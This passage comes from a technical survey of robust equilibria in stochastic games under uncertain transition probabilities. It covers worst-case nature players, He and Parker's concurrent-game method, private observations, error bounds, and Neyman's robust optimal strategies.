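A player who assumes the best case has a convex payoff instead, and the argument fails. Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 also receives a bonus $c>0$ with probability $p$ after heads and $1-p$ after tails, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If player 1 shows heads with probability $x$, the expected bonus is $c\min(x,1-x)$ in the worst case and $c\max(x,1-x)$ in the best. A pessimistic player 1 can toss a fair coin in equilibrium, but an optimistic one always prefers a pure strategy, because any mixing lowers the best-case bonus. Player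 2 then mismatches player 1's choice, player 1 wants to switch, and so the game has no equilibrium.

A zero-sum game also stops being zero-sum when each player evaluates it under their own worst case. Suppose player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if a coin lands heads and loses 1 otherwise, and the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each player expects −0.2 in their worst case, so their robust values add up to −0.4. Kardeş and colleagues note that the robust version of a zero-sum game can have several equilibria with different values, which makes it harder to solve than the original. They describe an equilibrium by a system of polynomial equations and inequalities and apply it to a computer network, where one player sets a server's speed and the other controls the flow of data to it. With 30 states and two actions per player, a standard solver needed less than four minutes.

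The size of the uncertainty set can also determine which equilibria exist. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) scales the uncertainty from 0, where the players know the game exactly, to 1, and studies how the equilibria change. In the table above, let $p$ range over $0.3\pm0.1\delta$. At $\delta=0$, player 2 gets 0.7 from either reply to B, so (B, B) is an equilibrium. For any $\delta>0$, a player 2 who assumes the worst expects only $0.7-0.1\delta$ from B, so (B, B) is no longer an equilibrium. If nature instead minimizes the players' total payoff, player 2 expects $0.7+0.1\delta$ from B and has more reason to play it.

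### One nature for everybody

He and Parker study *concurrent stochastic games*, in which the players choose simultaneously and everyone sees the state. Each transition probability lies in a known interval, and nature chooses the probabilities independently for each state and joint action. They convert the game into an ordinary one by adding nature as a player, much as in the conversion of a robust POMDP. After the players choose a joint action $a$ in state $s$, nature sees both and picks a corner of the polytope of possible distributions for the next state.

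In a zero-sum game, nature opposes player 1 and so has the same goal as player 2. Player 2 can make nature's choices as well, and learns nothing new by doing so because everybody sees everything. The result is a two-player zero-sum game, and its value is the most that player 1 can guarantee. It satisfies Shapley's equation with an additional minimum:

$$v(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[R(s,a)+\min_{P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\,v(s')\Big]_{a}.$$

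If nature's choices are independent, it doesn't matter whether nature moves first, as with robust POMDPs. For each joint action, the worst distribution depends only on the values $v(s')$, not on how likely the players are to choose that action.

He and Parker also state that, in the zero-sum case, the equilibria of the converted game are exactly the profiles that are equilibria under every model. A profile that is an equilibrium under every model is an equilibrium of the converted game, but the converse is false. Suppose player 1 wins with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 after action a and between 0.2 and 0.8 after action b, while player 2 has nothing to decide. In the converted game player 1 chooses b, which guarantees a winning probability of at least 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a. But if the true probabilities are 0.9 for a and 0.2 for b, a is better, so choosing b is not an equilibrium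 under every model. The error doesn't affect the value or the strategy that guarantees it.

If the payoffs don't sum to zero, nature minimises the players' total payoff. Neither player has this goal, so nature becomes a third player instead of merging with one of them. Nature needs only finitely many choices, the corners, so the three-player game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem in the one-shot case and by Fink's theorem in the discounted case. He and Parker study undiscounted infinite-horizon goals, such as reaching a target. For these they look for $\varepsilon$-equilibria and assume that play reaches the targets with certainty whatever the players do.

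Adding up payoffs has the drawback that the result depends on the units. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number never changes the equilibria of an ordinary game. But if player 2's payoffs in the table are tripled, the total at (B, B) is $2p+3(1-p)=3-p$, and nature picks $p=0.4$ instead of 0.2. Player 2 then gets 1.8 from B and 2.1 from A, so (B, B) is no longer an equilibrium.

He and Parker use the three-player game only to find candidate profiles. For each one, they compute the most that any player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and they discard the profile if this gain exceeds $\varepsilon$. In the table, player 2 gains 0.1 by deviating from (B, B) at $p=0.4$, so (B, B) survives only if $\varepsilon\ge0.1$. From the remaining profiles, they pick the one with the highest worst-case total.

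A robust Nash equilibrium may not exist, even when each particular game in the set has an equilibrium. Suppose a player must choose between two actions that succeed with unknown probabilities $p$ and $q$, known only to lie in overlapping intervals. One action is best for some values and the other for others, so no strategy, even a randomized one, is a best reply for all of them. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) therefore includes a test for this case in its method for learning the transition probabilities from play.

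The extra player can greatly increase the running time. He and Parker tested their method on standard examples, allowing each uncertain probability to be off by a small amount. In the zero-sum examples, uncertainty at most doubled the running time, even with more than two million states. In a non-zero-sum example with about 20,000 states, where two robots had to reach their goals without colliding, the running time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. Allowing an error of up to 0.01 in each probability lowered the sum of the robots' success probabilities from 0.49 to 0.40.

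### When the players have private observations

Kardeş et al. and He and Parker assume that every player sees the state. The results for robust POMDPs cover hidden states but only one agent. With several agents and private observations, an equilibrium still exists under two of the three definitions, because the earlier proofs extend to them.

The first case is a game with a finite horizon and perfect recall, in which each player's worst case is taken separately. Each player has finitely many complete plans. For any fixed behaviour of nature, a player's payoff is linear in their own lottery over plans, so their worst-case payoff is concave in it. Since rewards are bounded, the worst-case payoff is also continuous in everyone's lotteries, whatever the uncertainty set. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem gives an equivalent one in behavioural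 strategies. With discounting and an infinite horizon, the same argument works for realization plans. A worst choice for nature need not exist, because nature is not a player here and only the infimum enters the payoffs.

If a single nature tries to minimize the agents' total reward and has finitely many choices, it is one more player in a POSG. The finite-horizon theorem allows any number of players and any rewards, so an equilibrium exists. If nature has infinitely many choices, it may lack a best reply, as in the one-agent game with an open interval.

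Private observations do invalidate the shortcut for zero-sum games. If player 2 makes nature's choices, player 2 also learns what nature knows. In the two-table game where only player 1 knows the table, player 2 would learn the table if nature sees it, and player 1's total would fall from ¾ to 0. If player 2 and nature stay separate, they are a team whose members know different things. The highest payoff player 1 can guarantee may then be less than the lowest payoff to which the team can hold player 1, as happened with the uncoordinated teammates in the guessing game.

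There may be no strategy profile that is an equilibrium under every model, even with one agent who sees everything, so private observations can't be the cause. But an approximate version always exists if the uncertainty is small and the horizon is finite.

### Equilibria that survive small errors

Suppose the players compute an ordinary equilibrium from estimated probabilities. At each transition, the true probability of any set of next states and observations differs from the estimate by at most $\eta$. With $H$ stages and rewards in a range of width $D$, any strategy profile's payoffs change by at most

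$$\eta D\,\big[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1\big]=\tfrac12\,\eta D\,H(H-1),$$

because an error at one transition can affect only the stages after it. Nobody can then gain more than $\eta D H(H-1)$ by deviating in the true game. For ten stages, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta=0.001$, that is 0.09. The bound holds with private observations too, and it covers every model within $\eta$ of the estimate at once.

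For this kind of stability, the players only check that their strategies remain nearly optimal when the model changes slightly. They don't sacrifice anything to guard against the worst case.

Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, asks for the same property when the uncertainty concerns the players' patience. A player's total is a weighted average of the stage rewards, with weights that never increase over time, as in discounting or the average over $n$ stages. Two sets of weights are close if they differ by little at every stage. A game has *robust optimal strategies* if, for every $\varepsilon$, each player has a single strategy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for all sufficiently close weights, and the resulting payoffs differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

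Closeness in this sense is a demanding test, because any two very patient players count as close. In the Big Match, discounting with $\gamma=0.99$ gives the first stage a weight of 0.01, while the average over 10,000 stages gives every stage a weight of 0.0001, so the two weights differ by less than 0.01 at every stage. Player 1's optimal strategy for the discounted game stops with probability about 0.0099 at each stage. If player 2 always plays Right in the long game, this strategy earns player 1 a payoff of 1 per stage for about 100 stages on average and then 0 forever. The average payoff is about 0.01, compared with the discounted game's value of ½. A robust strategy has to react to past play, as Blackwell and Ferguson's does.

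Neyman proves that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has robust optimal strategies if the players see the state. The proof uses the uniform value, which Mertens and Neyman had shown to exist. For non-zero-sum games, the corresponding condition is that some strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium, with nearly the same payoffs, in all sufficiently long games. This condition holds for all finite games with two players. Whether it holds for three or more players is an open question, although a mediator who sends the players private recommendations during play can always make it hold.

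Some of these results allow private information. Neyman reports that robust optimal strategies and robust equilibria exist in two-player repeated games where only one player knows the fixed payoff table and both see all the actions. They may not exist if each player has private information about the table, or if neither sees a changing state, as in Ziliotto's seven-state game, because such games may have no uniform value.

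Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to handle when play has no last stage. Suppose a model keeps play forever in a state with a payoff of 1 per stage, but play actually moves with probability 0.000001 per stage to a state with a payoff of 0 forever. The long-run average payoff is then 0 instead of 1, however small the error. Eilon Solan proved in 2003 that the uniform values of finite zero-sum games converge if the transition probabilities converge and every transition that is impossible in the limiting game is also impossible in the approximating games. His near-optimal strategies may differ from one approximating game to the next. Neyman leaves open whether a single strategy can be nearly optimal for all sufficiently close transition probabilities.
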